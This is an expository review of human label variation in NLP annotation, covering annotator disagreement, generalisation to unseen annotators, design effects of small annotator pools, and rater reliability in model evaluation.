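| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
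| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than annotators giving their personal opinions, and both groups tended to disagree about the same tweets. A research team can therefore believe it is applying a standard when it is collecting opinions. Röttger and colleagues think many datasets have this problem, because their builders neither encouraged personal judgement nor gave annotators enough guidance to replace it. Such labels don't represent a known range of views or a consistent policy.

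Suppose that 13 of 20 annotators call a post hateful. In a descriptive project, the result is that 65% of them found it hateful, and reducing this to "hateful" would discard what the project set out to learn. In a prescriptive project, the same split means that either some annotators misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines don't cover the post, so the project should retrain the annotators or rewrite the guidelines. Agreement is therefore a useful, though imperfect, check on label quality in a prescriptive project, but not in a descriptive one.

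Aroyo and Welty are more suspicious of detailed guidelines. They argue that these remove disagreement without improving the labels, because annotators have to make choices they don't believe in. One set of guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as static. They therefore had to record that Monica Lewinsky was located in the nation's capital when the sentence said she "came here to get away from the chaos in" it, although she had apparently left. Their objection is a good one if a dataset is meant to teach a model what sentences mean. It is weaker for content moderation, where a label is correct if it follows the platform's policy.

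If a project publishes its guidelines, prescriptive annotation also makes the chosen belief public, so people can challenge it. But whoever chooses that belief may ignore minority views. Guidelines never cover every case, and annotators will use personal judgement for the rest, so Röttger and colleagues recommend a varied group of annotators even for prescriptive work.

### Separating mistakes from differences

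Critics of perspectivism point out that annotators also misread sentences and click the wrong button, and that keeping every label keeps these errors. To separate these errors from real differences in judgement, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, built the dataset that Chen's and Chew's teams later used. Its four annotators (three master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers) could give a sentence pair more than one label. They produced 1,933 combinations of label and explanation for the 500 pairs.

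In the later anonymous review, each annotator judged everyone's explanations, including their own. The researchers counted a label as an error for an item only if none of the annotators who had given it endorsed their own explanation.

In one item, four annotators read that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" and judged whether preprints can cost as much as $5. One chose entailment, but all four later rejected the explanation for that label. Two chose neutral because the text gives no maximum price, and all four accepted that reason. The fourth chose contradiction because 5 or 6 cents is not $5. Two of the others accepted this reasoning, but the fourth annotator later rejected it, so contradiction was an error under the researchers' rule.

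| Labels counted | Different labels across the 500 items | Average per item | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Labels that at least one of their own authors still accepted | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels with an explanation that most of the other annotators accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Under the researchers' rule, about 15% of the labels were errors, but many items still had more than one defensible label after these were removed. The average number of defensible labels per item is higher than it would be for typical inference data, because the researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

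The rule can misjudge labels, because an annotator who has just read three other explanations may give up a reasonable view, and one who makes the same mistake twice will approve the wrong label. But it doesn't treat a label as wrong merely because few people chose it. An earlier project had collected labels from 100 crowdworkers for each of the same items. Of the 100 VariErr labels with the least support from that crowd, only 35 were errors by the rule. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead ranked labels by how many of the other three annotators' judgements supported them, 47 of the bottom 100 were errors. Three trained people who read one another's reasons were therefore better at finding mistakes than a large crowd that only chose labels, which is a point in favour of small pools.

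The reviews also make it possible to test whether a task has one truth or several. Chew and colleagues model the log-odds that judge k accepts labeller i's answer to item j as

α + uᵢ + vₖ + tⱼ + wᵢₖ

where α is a baseline, uᵢ is how acceptable that labeller's answers generally are, vₖ is the judge's leniency, tⱼ is how easy the item is, and wᵢₖ is any extra tendency of that judge to accept that labeller's answers. If t varies far more than the other terms, people mostly struggle with the same items, which fits a single truth. If u and w vary most, the differences follow particular people and pairs of people, which suggests several consistent ways of reading. Chew and colleagues expect most tasks to fall somewhere in between. With only four annotators, VariErr provides little evidence about w.

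Perspectivists still screen out careless workers. Aroyo and Welty first set aside the unclear sentences, then look for people who consistently disagree with the crowd and with every other worker. Someone with an unusual but coherent outlook should agree with at least a few others. But in a pool of seven, the only person with a particular outlook may agree with nobody and look like a careless worker.

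The share of disagreement that comes from error differs by task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between AI answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely errors. Differences in interpretation also need not follow social groups. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), which studies how people interpret unstated links between sentences, notes that researchers have not connected this variation to annotators' demographics.

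### Tasks with right answers, and systems that must decide

Aroyo and Welty claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", but their evidence doesn't require this. Plank accepts that a single label makes sense when people largely agree, as they do about whether a photograph contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is. A question can also have a right answer when people disagree, since doctors can disagree about a diagnosis that a later test settles.

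Annotators sometimes disagree because they are answering different questions. One of Aroyo and Welty's sentences said that a physician had identified "the relationship between" haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts labelled the relation as "causes" because they knew that haemophilia causes the disease, but crowdworkers did not, because the sentence doesn't say so. The experts were right about the medical fact, but only the crowdworkers had answered the question of what the sentence expressed. A clearer instruction could resolve this kind of disagreement without anyone having to accept more than one correct label.

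A practical objection is that a deployed filter must either remove a comment or leave it up, even when its annotators disagreed. Perspectivists can reply that this decision doesn't have to be made when the data is labelled. Suppose 40% of annotators call one comment abusive and none of them call another abusive. A majority vote marks both "not abusive", so those labels don't train a model to distinguish them. If the dataset keeps the percentages, the platform can remove comments above, say, 30%, or send them to a moderator. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski similarly want models to pass on uncertainty so that each application can handle it differently. Researchers have developed several algorithms for this purpose that learn from individual labels.

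The platform could then choose its threshold, explain it and change it, instead of having majority voting set it. But the 40% would still describe only the people who labelled the comment. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative range of opinion on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators from the relevant population. Sap and colleagues had 641 people rate the same posts, but only for a set of 15. With three annotators per comment, as in many datasets, the only possible results are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. A comment that 40% of the population finds abusive would get no "abusive" votes about 22% of the time.

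## Do models fail on annotators they have not seen?

If models learn the habits of a few annotators, they should do worse on examples by people whose work was not in the training data. Researchers have tested this several times since 2019, and accuracy sometimes falls sharply, but the results vary widely between datasets and even between annotators in one dataset. Later papers tend to simplify these results. Geva and colleagues, who ran the first test, wrote that models "often" fail to generalize, but *A Survey of Parameters Associated with the Quality of Benchmarks in NLP* (2022) cites their test for the claim that models "do not generalize" to new annotators.

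### Splitting the data by annotator

A random split puts almost every writer in both the training set and the test set. If a project tests on a random 10% of OpenBookQA's questions, the average writer will have about 58 questions in the training set and 7 in the test set. Anything the model learns about that writer's style in training can help it answer their test questions.

An annotator-disjoint split prevents this, but holding out someone who wrote a quarter of the data also leaves much less to train on. Geva and colleagues therefore compared each annotator-disjoint split with a random split of the same size.

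When several people judge the same item, splitting the data by annotator can leave the same text in both the training and test sets. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), which studies people's verdicts on social situations, therefore uses three splits: one random, one by situation and one by annotator. In earlier work on this task, the split by situation was the hardest, so models seem to have had more difficulty with new situations than with new annotators.

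Some benchmarks have used annotator-disjoint splits from the start. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021) introduced a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it would be common to find a penguin in Miami. The training set has 2,290 questions by 23 writers, and the test set has 490 by six others. Without a random split for comparison, we can't tell how much higher the score would have been on one.

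### Geva's tests on new writers

Geva and colleagues made ten annotator-disjoint splits of each of their three benchmarks. Five splits each held out one of the annotators who wrote the most examples, and the other five each held out five annotators who wrote few. The table shows BERT's accuracy on each split minus its accuracy on a random split of the same size, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Five busiest writers, one at a time | Average | Five groups of minor writers | Average |
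|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −0.9, −13.5, −5.8, +8.2, +3.1 | −1.8 | −14.7, −19.4, −12.4, −13.7, −23.3 | −16.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | +4.2, +7.7, −2.8, −3.8, +1.6 | +1.4 | −9.5, +6.5, −6.1, +1.6, +1.8 | −1.1 |
| MNLI | −2.5, −3.0, +2.9, +0.8, +4.6 | +0.6 | +2.5, −1.1, −4.6, −1.5, +0.5 | −0.8 |

Accuracy fell consistently only for OpenBookQA's minor writers, dropping by 12 to 23 points in all five groups. If a rise and a fall were equally likely for each group, all five would fall about 3% of the time. Everywhere else, the rises and falls roughly cancelled out.

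The OpenBookQA test sets were very small, however. Each of the five groups had written between 0.8% and 2.4% of the questions, or about 44 to 131. With 44 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 7.5 points. Geva and colleagues repeated the training nine times for these groups because the results varied so much, and the standard deviations were still between 5.5 and 8.5 points. Repetition averages out differences between training runs, but it doesn't reduce the error from testing on so few questions. Chance is unlikely to explain all five falls in accuracy, but the size of each one is very uncertain.

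CommonsenseQA's groups were just as small, and their standard deviations were 7 to 11 points, so even the fall of 9.5 points could be noise. MNLI's groups had written 6,000 to 7,200 examples each, so its changes are smaller but much more reliable. They show that a new group of writers can be easier or harder for a model than average.

The fall on OpenBookQA also calls for caution because its minor writers contributed so little that even a random split would give a model few of their questions to train on. The random test set contains mostly questions by the five busiest writers, who produced 53% of the dataset. The fall therefore reflects how much better BERT did on those writers' questions than on questions by the minor writers. Critics of small pools worry about this kind of gap, but it would also appear if the minor writers' questions were harder.

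### Harder questions or unfamiliar writers

Annotators differ in how hard their examples are. *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian inference dataset, has one test set written by experts and another by lay writers. The experts' hypotheses shared fewer words with the premises and used a more varied vocabulary. If a model trained on lay writing did worse on the experts' set, the cause could be the unfamiliar writers or the harder sentences.

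A little notation separates the two. Let A be a model's accuracy on an ordinary random split. For a writer z, let K be its accuracy on z's examples when it has trained on some of z's other work, and U its accuracy when it has trained on none. Then

U − A = (U − K) + (K − A)

An annotator-disjoint split measures the left-hand side. The first term on the right is the effect of leaving the writer out of training, which is what matters for annotator bias. The second is how easy the writer's examples are compared with the average. If the writer's questions are easy, the split can therefore show no loss, or even a gain, when leaving the writer out has greatly reduced the model's performance on those questions.

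*What Gives the Answer Away?* tested this on TVQA, a benchmark of questions about television clips with five possible answers each, using questions from the ten people who wrote the most. The researchers gave RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, the questions and answers but not the clips, so its score measured only how well it could guess. It scored 50.6% when all ten writers appeared in both the training and test sets. When the researchers left one writer at a time out of training, accuracy fell for nine of them, by 1.7 to 20.6 points, and rose by 23.2 points for the tenth.

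For each writer, the researchers also trained a separate model on 1,980 of that writer's questions and tested it on 220 others, which gives a rough value for K. The paper reports these scores for four writers, identified by codes, and the table uses them to break down each change.

| Writer | Trained on the same writer (K) | Trained on the other nine (U) | Effect of not knowing the writer (U − K) | Effect of how easy the questions are (K − A) | Total change |
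|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w118 | 90.0% | 73.8% | −16.2 | +39.4 | +23.2 |
| w14 | 64.5% | 48.9% | −15.6 | +13.9 | −1.7 |
| w24 | 31.4% | 30.5% | −0.9 | −19.2 | −20.1 |
| w313 | 24.6% | 30.0% | +5.4 | −26.0 | −20.6 |

Unfamiliarity explained almost none of the fall for the two writers with the largest total falls. Their questions were hard to guess even for a model trained on their own work. Unfamiliarity caused the greatest loss for the writer with the large rise, but that writer's questions were so easy to guess that the total was still positive. K is only approximate here because each of these models learned from one person's questions and had much less data.

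The average over all ten writers, a fall of 8.2 points, is better evidence, since their easy and hard questions should largely cancel out if each writer supplied a similar share of the ordinary test set. With only ten writers and such different results, the standard error is about 4 points, so the true fall could be small or quite large. The fall is also in the model's ability to guess without seeing the clips, and a model that could see them might depend less on guessing.

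Geva and colleagues tried to rule out difficulty in another way. They took the splits that held out one of the busiest writers and moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that person's examples into the training set, removing an equal number of other examples to keep its size the same. They reasoned that if the writer's examples were inherently hard, training on a few of them should make little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five writers. On MNLI it barely changed, so they concluded that the differences between MNLI's writers were mostly due to difficulty.

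This is good evidence that training on a writer's examples helps a model with that writer's other examples. It doesn't show what caused the large drops on OpenBookQA, because those came from the groups of minor writers and the experiment covered only the busiest ones. The gain may also not come from style, since moving some of a CommonsenseQA writer's questions into training can give the model questions on the same concepts as those left in the test set.

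The size of the rise is also hard to reconcile with the earlier results. Before the researchers moved any examples, models scored between 3.8 points below and 7.7 points above the random-split score on questions by CommonsenseQA's five busiest writers. Adding at least 10 points to each of these results would put them about 12 points above the random-split score on average. But these five people wrote 70% of the dataset, and a model trained on a random split has seen even more of their work, so it should do at least as well on their questions. Its overall score could then be as low as reported only if it did more than 25 points worse than average on everyone else's questions. The results for the minor writers show no sign of such a gap, so the experiment probably overstates the benefit.

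### A replication that did not find the fall

Malaviya and colleagues wrote that they "replicate this result" on their own dataset, but the numbers in their paper don't support this. They trained models on questions from roughly a third of the annotators and tested them on questions from the rest. They chose the training annotators either at random or by who scored highest on one of the shortcut habits. For comparison, they made random splits that ignored who had written each question. The training sets in each row are the same size, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over three runs.

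| Habit used to choose annotators | Trained on those most prone to it | Trained on random annotators | Trained on random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending little time | 84.3% | 87.4% ± 1.2 | 87.1% ± 0.6 |
| Making little effort | 85.1% | 88.6% ± 1.0 | 86.3% ± 1.8 |
| Writing the right answer first | 87.3% | 87.9% ± 0.9 | 88.1% ± 1.6 |
| Using the start or end of the passage | 84.8% | 88.1% ± 0.8 | 88.4% ± 0.6 |
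| Repeating oneself | 86.9% | 86.6% ± 2.2 | 87.5% ± 0.7 |
| Copying | 83.8% | 86.9% ± 1.8 | 87.5% ± 1.0 |
| All habits combined | 83.4% | 86.9% ± 0.8 | 87.5% ± 0.8 |

If models failed on new annotators, the third column would be clearly lower than the fourth. In six of the seven rows, the two are within about one standard deviation. In the other, the models did 2.3 points better on new annotators. The average difference over all seven rows is zero.

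Training on shortcut-prone annotators lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 3.5 points in five rows and by almost nothing in the other two. Malaviya and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models specialise in those annotators' examples, but harder test questions could also explain it. The shortcut-prone annotators' questions had been the easiest for restricted models to answer, and putting them in the training set removes them from the test set. The remaining test questions were therefore probably harder than average, which would lower the score even if the training data were just as good. Testing every model on the same questions would have avoided this.

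The lack of a general fall is less surprising given how the team collected the data. They asked each annotator to do at most eight tasks of four questions, so one person should have written no more than 32 of the 1,225 questions. The models also reached about 87% after training on only 332 to 415 questions, which suggests they already had most of the knowledge the task required.

### Evidence from larger datasets

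Geva's warning influenced a much larger inference dataset. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to write hypotheses that would fool a current model. They did this in three rounds, training a stronger model each time. The training set has 162,865 pairs, and the test set of 3,200 includes pairs by writers whose work the researchers kept out of training. The table compares accuracy on the whole test set with accuracy on those writers' pairs.

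| Model | Training data | Whole test set | New writers only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI and MNLI | 19.8% | 19.9% | +0.1 |
| BERT | The same, plus FEVER and Adversarial NLI | 49.3% | 44.2% | −5.1 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI and MNLI | 31.1% | 31.4% | +0.3 |
| RoBERTa | The same, plus FEVER and Adversarial NLI | 53.7% | 49.7% | −4.0 |
| XLNet | All four datasets | 55.1% | 52.0% | −3.1 |

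The differences fit the pattern annotator bias would produce, although Nie and colleagues call them "negligible" and conclude that their models don't rely too much on writing style. Models that had not trained on Adversarial NLI did equally well on both sets, so the new writers' pairs were apparently no harder. The gap appeared only after models trained on the other writers' pairs. FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, didn't cause it, because RoBERTa did slightly better on the new writers' pairs after training on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER.

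A different mix of rounds is also unlikely to be the reason. Before training on the new data, BERT got every first-round pair wrong and about 29% of later pairs right, so its two scores would have differed if the new writers had contributed an unusual share of first-round pairs.

A loss of 3 to 5 points matters, but it is far from a failure to generalise. Training on the larger collection raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 22.6 points on the whole test set and by 18.3 on the new writers, so nearly a fifth of the improvement didn't carry over. The true gap between familiar and new writers is larger than the table shows, because the whole test set includes the new writers' pairs. The main weakness of this evidence is that the models used to check difficulty got most of the pairs wrong, so their accuracy may not reflect what makes a pair hard for a better model.

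Results on SQuAD, a benchmark of more than 100,000 questions answered by short stretches of Wikipedia text, are evidence that models can handle questions from annotators they have not seen. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) collected new questions with the original instructions, interface and worker requirements, then tested more than 100 existing models on them. On 7,938 new Wikipedia questions, the models' F1 scores differed from their original scores by 1.5 points on average, and by less than 2.7 points for 95% of models. Some of the original workers may have taken part again, but after several years most of the question writers were probably new.

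For SQuAD, changing the source text mattered much more than changing the question writers. When workers wrote questions in the same way about other material, average scores fell by 3.8 points for *New York Times* articles, 14.0 for Reddit posts and 17.4 for Amazon reviews. The researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set, and their own scores fell by at most 3 points, so the new questions weren't much harder for people. But the new workers followed the old instructions, so the study couldn't detect habits that come from the instructions.

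### Tests with newer models

There doesn't seem to be a published repeat of Geva's experiments with models from 2024 to 2026. One of the nearest recent studies, *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026), compared a random split of social media posts with one that kept each author's posts together. The F1 score was about 90% on the random split and 89.3% on the other. The posts came from ordinary users, not people hired to write examples for particular labels, so they were less likely to contain clues to the answer.

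*Beyond Demographics* (2025) fine-tuned large language models to predict how individuals would rate a text, splitting the data by text in one setup and by annotator in another. A model may score low on new annotators only because people with similar backgrounds disagree, even if it learned no shortcut. The same applies to tests of annotator embeddings (learned representations of individual annotators) on new people, as in *You Are What You Annotate* (2023), and to OpenAI's test of a chat model on the preferences of held-out labellers.

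One reason for the lack of replications is that outsiders often can't make an annotator-disjoint split. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, point out that datasets often omit information about users and sources, either for privacy or because nobody included it. They instead grouped hate speech examples by how a trained model represented them internally, and kept whole groups out of training. On a Reddit dataset, F1 for the hate class was about 82% on random splits and mostly between 0 and 25% on their hardest split. A split can therefore lower F1 greatly without using annotator identities. If an annotator's examples share a topic or a type of reasoning, holding out that person may lower the score for the same reason.

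When a developer prompts a current general-purpose model to answer OpenBookQA without training it on the benchmark, all the question writers are "unseen" unless their questions were already in the model's training data. If they weren't, the model has had no chance to learn those writers' habits from the benchmark. Annotator bias is still a concern when developers train models on human examples or judgements.

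### What might explain the differences

Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI was less affected because it is much larger and its writers shared the work more evenly. Neither factor alone predicts the results well. The work was most concentrated in CommonsenseQA, but only OpenBookQA showed a consistent fall. Malaviya's training sets were the smallest, yet they showed no fall, and Adversarial NLI showed a modest one despite being large.

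The amount each person wrote may matter more than the total. Malaviya's dataset had 32 questions per person, which gave a model little chance to learn anyone's habits. TVQA's ten writers had supplied at least 2,200 each, and accuracy on their questions fell by 8 points on average when they were held out. But MNLI's busiest writer produced 38,600 examples, and accuracy fell by only 2.5 points when that person was held out. Perhaps BERT learned enough about the task from the other 364,000 examples to make up for the loss. If so, a large contribution from one person would do the most harm when the rest of the dataset is small, which is plausible but untested.

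The effect of free writing is harder to assess. All the clear drops in performance on unseen annotators come from tasks in which people wrote the examples, which fits the idea that annotators leave more personal traces in the data when they write examples than when they judge them. However, none of these studies compared writing and judging on the same material.

Model size probably matters too, since Parmar's larger models were less affected by instruction patterns. A model that can already do a task gains less from a writer's favourite phrases. Geva and colleagues tested only the smaller standard version of BERT, whose accuracy on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA was little above 50%. In *Adversarial NLI*, RoBERTa and XLNet lost less accuracy than BERT, but the three models differ in more than size.

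### A study that would settle it

A better study would cancel out differences in how difficult each writer's questions are. Suppose a team hires 60 people to write 1,000 questions each, with the same instructions and randomly assigned subjects. At CommonsenseQA's cost of $0.33 per question, the writing would cost about $20,000. The team sets aside 100 of each person's questions for testing, then trains models on different selections of the rest.

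| Training set | Writers | Questions per writer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, few writers | 5 | 900 | 4,500 |
| Small, many writers | 50 | 90 | 4,500 |
| Large, many writers | 50 | 900 | 45,000 |

By repeating the training with different writers, the team could test each person's 100 questions on models trained with and without that person's other work. The average difference between the two results is U − K, the effect of not training on the writer's work. The standard error would be under 2 points even if this effect varied as much between these 60 people as the total change did between TVQA's ten writers.

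Comparing the first two training sets would show whether concentration matters for a fixed amount of data, and comparing the last two would show whether more data reduces the loss. The team could repeat the experiment with models of several sizes, including current ones, and ask another group to judge existing answers instead of writing questions. A second set of writers with different instructions would show how much the instructions contribute.

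## How many annotators are enough, and which ones

Until someone runs such a study, the best guide to the size of an annotator pool comes from survey statistics. Answers collected by the same interviewer tend to resemble one another, as do labels from the same annotator. Suppose 20 people have labelled 10,000 comments and the project can afford to have 10,000 more labelled. If the aim is to learn how often people in general would call a comment toxic, hiring another 20 people to label the new comments is far better than giving them to the same 20.

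### Why more items don't replace more people

Suppose each annotator labels m items and each item gets one label. The variance of the average label is then larger than it would be for independent labels by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Statisticians call this the design effect. Here ρ is the correlation between two labels by the same annotator, which is also the share of the variation in labels due to differences between annotators. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent labels that would be equally informative.

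A ρ of 0.05 sounds negligible. But if annotators call half of all comments toxic on average, it means that about a third of them have personal rates below 39% or above 61%. With 20 annotators and 10,000 comments, m is 500 and the effective sample size is

10,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.05) = 385

The table gives the effective size of 10,000 labels for other pools.

| Annotators | Items each | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.20 |
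|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 476 | 99 | 25 |
| 20 | 500 | 1,669 | 385 | 99 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,025 | 1,681 | 481 |
| 500 | 20 | 8,403 | 5,128 | 2,083 |

If ρ is 0.05, having the same 20 people label another 10,000 comments raises the effective sample size only from 385 to 393, while having 20 new people label them doubles it to 771.

However many items they label, a group of annotators can't provide more information than their number divided by ρ, which is 400 for these 20 people. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) turns the formula round to find how many correlated judgements are worth n₀ independent ones:

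n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

When ρ is 0.05, 19 labels from one annotator are equivalent to 10 independent labels, and 361 are equivalent to 19. No number of labels from that annotator can match 20 independent ones.

Survey interviewers usually have much smaller workloads than annotators. *The anchoring method*, a paper on interviewer effects, gives 35 interviews per interviewer and a ρ of 0.03 as typical values, which are enough to double the variance. It also describes a large American telephone survey on health in which some state-level variances were at least ten times too small without a correction for these effects. More than 1,000 publications had used the survey, and a review found no evidence that many of them made the correction. ρ may well be larger in annotation, because annotators supply the answers themselves rather than only influencing other people's.

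These calculations are for estimating an average. A dataset's effective size also depends on which statistic is being estimated. In an experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. The design effect is only a rough guide for training. A classifier trained on 20 people's labels for 10,000 different comments can still learn a lot about language, but it learns much less about where people in general draw the line between toxic and acceptable.

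### Uneven workloads

The formula assumes that everyone does the same amount of work. When they don't, a useful summary is the effective number of annotators,

1 / Σ pₐ²

where pₐ is the share of the data that annotator a produced. If 20 people do equal shares, the effective number is 20. If one of them does half the work and the other 19 share the rest equally, it falls to 3.8.

The design effect accounts for the skew if m is replaced with the number of items divided by the effective number of annotators. In this example m becomes about 2,632, and the 10,000 labels are equivalent to only 75 independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the standard advice that the average workload is a reasonable substitute for m when workloads are unequal. Here the average is still 500, which would give 385 independent labels,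 about five times too many. The average is a safe substitute only when no annotator labels far more items than the others.

In Geva's three benchmarks, some writers wrote far more examples than others. Based on the busiest writers' shares, MNLI's 380 writers were equivalent to at most about 68 equally productive ones, OpenBookQA's 84 to at most about 12, and CommonsenseQA's 132 to at most about 10.

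### A benchmark with three raters

In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), Sadab and Sakhawat audited their own benchmark, in which eight language models expressed the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers each rated all eight models' answers for 290 Bangla sentences on a scale from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings. The raters used the scale very differently, with averages of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and their chance-adjusted agreement was almost zero (0.014).

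Researchers usually compare models by averaging the raters' scores and testing whether one model is consistently better across sentences. By that test, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly, but the result applies only to these three raters. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the raters as a sample from a larger population and tested for consistency across raters, none of the pairs differed significantly.

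They also removed one rater at a time.

| Raters | Top model | Rank of Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Gemma 3 27B | 3rd |
| Without the first | Claude 3 Haiku | 1st |
| Without the second | Gemma 3 27B | 4th |
| Without the third | Mistral Large | 8th (last) |

The paper's abstract states that the winner changes whichever rater they remove, but the results show this for only two of the three.

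To find out how many raters would be enough, they calculated the reliability of the ranking for nₚ sentences and nᵣ raters:

G = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛᵣ/nᵣ + σ²ₚₛ/nₚ + σ²ₚₛᵣ/(nₚnᵣ))

- σ²ₛ is the variance between the models' overall quality.
- σ²ₛᵣ measures how much raters differ in which models they favour.
- σ²ₚₛ measures how much the models' relative quality changes from sentence to sentence.
- σ²ₚₛᵣ is the remaining variation.

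G is 1 for a perfectly reliable ranking and 0 for one that is entirely noise. It was 0.336 for this benchmark. Reaching 0.8, a common standard, would take 27 raters with the same sentences, and reaching 0.9 would take 70. With three raters, no number of sentences would reach either level, because adding sentences does not reduce σ²ₛᵣ/nᵣ. The published variances imply that even unlimited sentences would raise G only to about 0.35.

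The estimate of twenty-seven raters is probably too low. The reported figures are consistent with calculating σ²ₛ as the variance of the eight models' average scores, which depends partly on which three people did the rating. The usual correction would subtract that part, leaving nothing here. These data therefore can't rule out that the models are equally good, in which case adding raters would not reveal a difference between them.

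Much of the disagreement came from one rater's preference for longer answers. That rater also gave about 0.33 points more for each extra emoji, while the other two gave 0.09 more and 0.02 less. The best and worst models were only 0.34 points apart, and models that used more emojis generally ranked higher.

The audit had only three raters, all university-educated and of similar age, so its estimates of how much people differ are imprecise. It also covers evaluation, not training. A model trained on these ratings could learn to add emojis, but the reliability formula can't predict how strong that tendency would be.

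### Treating repeated raters as new people

A significance test can also give false confidence if it treats every rating as coming from a different person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured this effect by resampling real ratings. They simulated one model that matched human raters and a worse one with some of its answers randomised. They calculated p-values, which measure how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

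One of their datasets was DICES-350, in which 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. With 5,000 ratings and 30% of the worse model's answers randomised, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when they kept the same raters across items. With 20% randomised, the difference was significant with 25,000 ratings when they ignored rater identity, but it was not significant even with 50,000 when they kept track of raters.

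In a set of social media comments where the same few people had rated batches of 20, the number of ratings needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The direction of this change is more certain than the exact numbers, because the simulations repeatedly sampled a limited set of raters and can't show what a much larger pool would add.

### More labels per item, or more items?

A project with a fixed budget also has to decide how many people should label each item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable when n documents had one rating each than when n/2 documents had two ratings each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that labelling fewer items, with as many as 100 responses per item, could make comparisons more reproducible.

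The two results are compatible because they depend on what the project measures. A project that only needs to know which system is better on average may learn more from rating a new document than from rating an old one again. But one rating per item isn't enough to measure how closely a model matches the range of human opinion on each item. In Pandita's simulations, the best number of ratings per item for measuring accuracy was 1 on the social media comments and 40 on the chatbot conversations. Measures that compared whole distributions of ratings usually needed more.

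The evidence from training is similarly mixed. *Unveiling the Multi-Annotation Process* (2023) trained models on the same sentence pairs with increasing numbers of labels, up to 100 each. Most models' performance against the majority label changed little. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) divided a fixed total of 150,000 labels in different ways. When 1,000 items had ten labels each and 140,000 had one, predictions were much closer to the distribution of human labels than when 150,000 items had one each (a divergence of 0.22 rather than 0.55, where 0 is a perfect match). A few items with many labels may therefore be enough to teach a model that people disagree. Neither study varied the size of the pool separately from the number of labels per item.

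Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, asked how many annotators are needed to measure polarisation, meaning ratings that form separate peaks. Their measure finds the largest rise between neighbouring ratings, moving away from the most common rating, and divides it by the share of people who chose the most common rating. If 50% of people choose 1, 10% choose 2 and 40% choose 3, the score is (40 − 10)/50 = 0.6. Estimates became steadier as they added annotators, but improved only slightly beyond about 20 per item.

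That figure comes mainly from DICES-350 and its companion DICES-990, because the other two datasets had only five or six annotators for most comments. Most DICES items were not polarised, and more divisive material might need more people. Twenty could also be too few to study a minority, because the measure requires at least three people from a group. A random panel of 20 has only a 32% chance of including that many from a group that makes up 10% of the population.

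### Does recruiting across demographic groups help?

A large pool can still be one-sided. The design effect accounts only for chance variation in who was hired, and 500 people from one city may share an outlook that the rest of the country doesn't. The usual remedy is to recruit by gender, age, race and similar characteristics, which works if those characteristics are related to the differences in outlook that affect the labels.

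Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found some evidence that annotators' demographics affect polarisation in their ratings. In four datasets on toxicity and hate speech, they compared polarisation within real demographic groups with polarisation within random groups of the same size. Race had a statistically significant effect in three datasets, and gender in two. The largest score was for transgender annotators, but it came from only 31 ratings.

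In two of the datasets, both with about five annotators per comment, some comments showed polarisation that no division of the annotators could explain. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suggest that the relevant group was missing from these panels. Panel size can't be the whole reason, since random panels of five drawn from DICES didn't have the problem.

These results are better evidence that groups matter than of how they matter. Under the paper's formula, a positive score means that a group's members disagree with each other more than members of a random group do, but the text describes it as disagreement with other groups. African American annotators also had a negative score in one DICES dataset and a positive score in the other.

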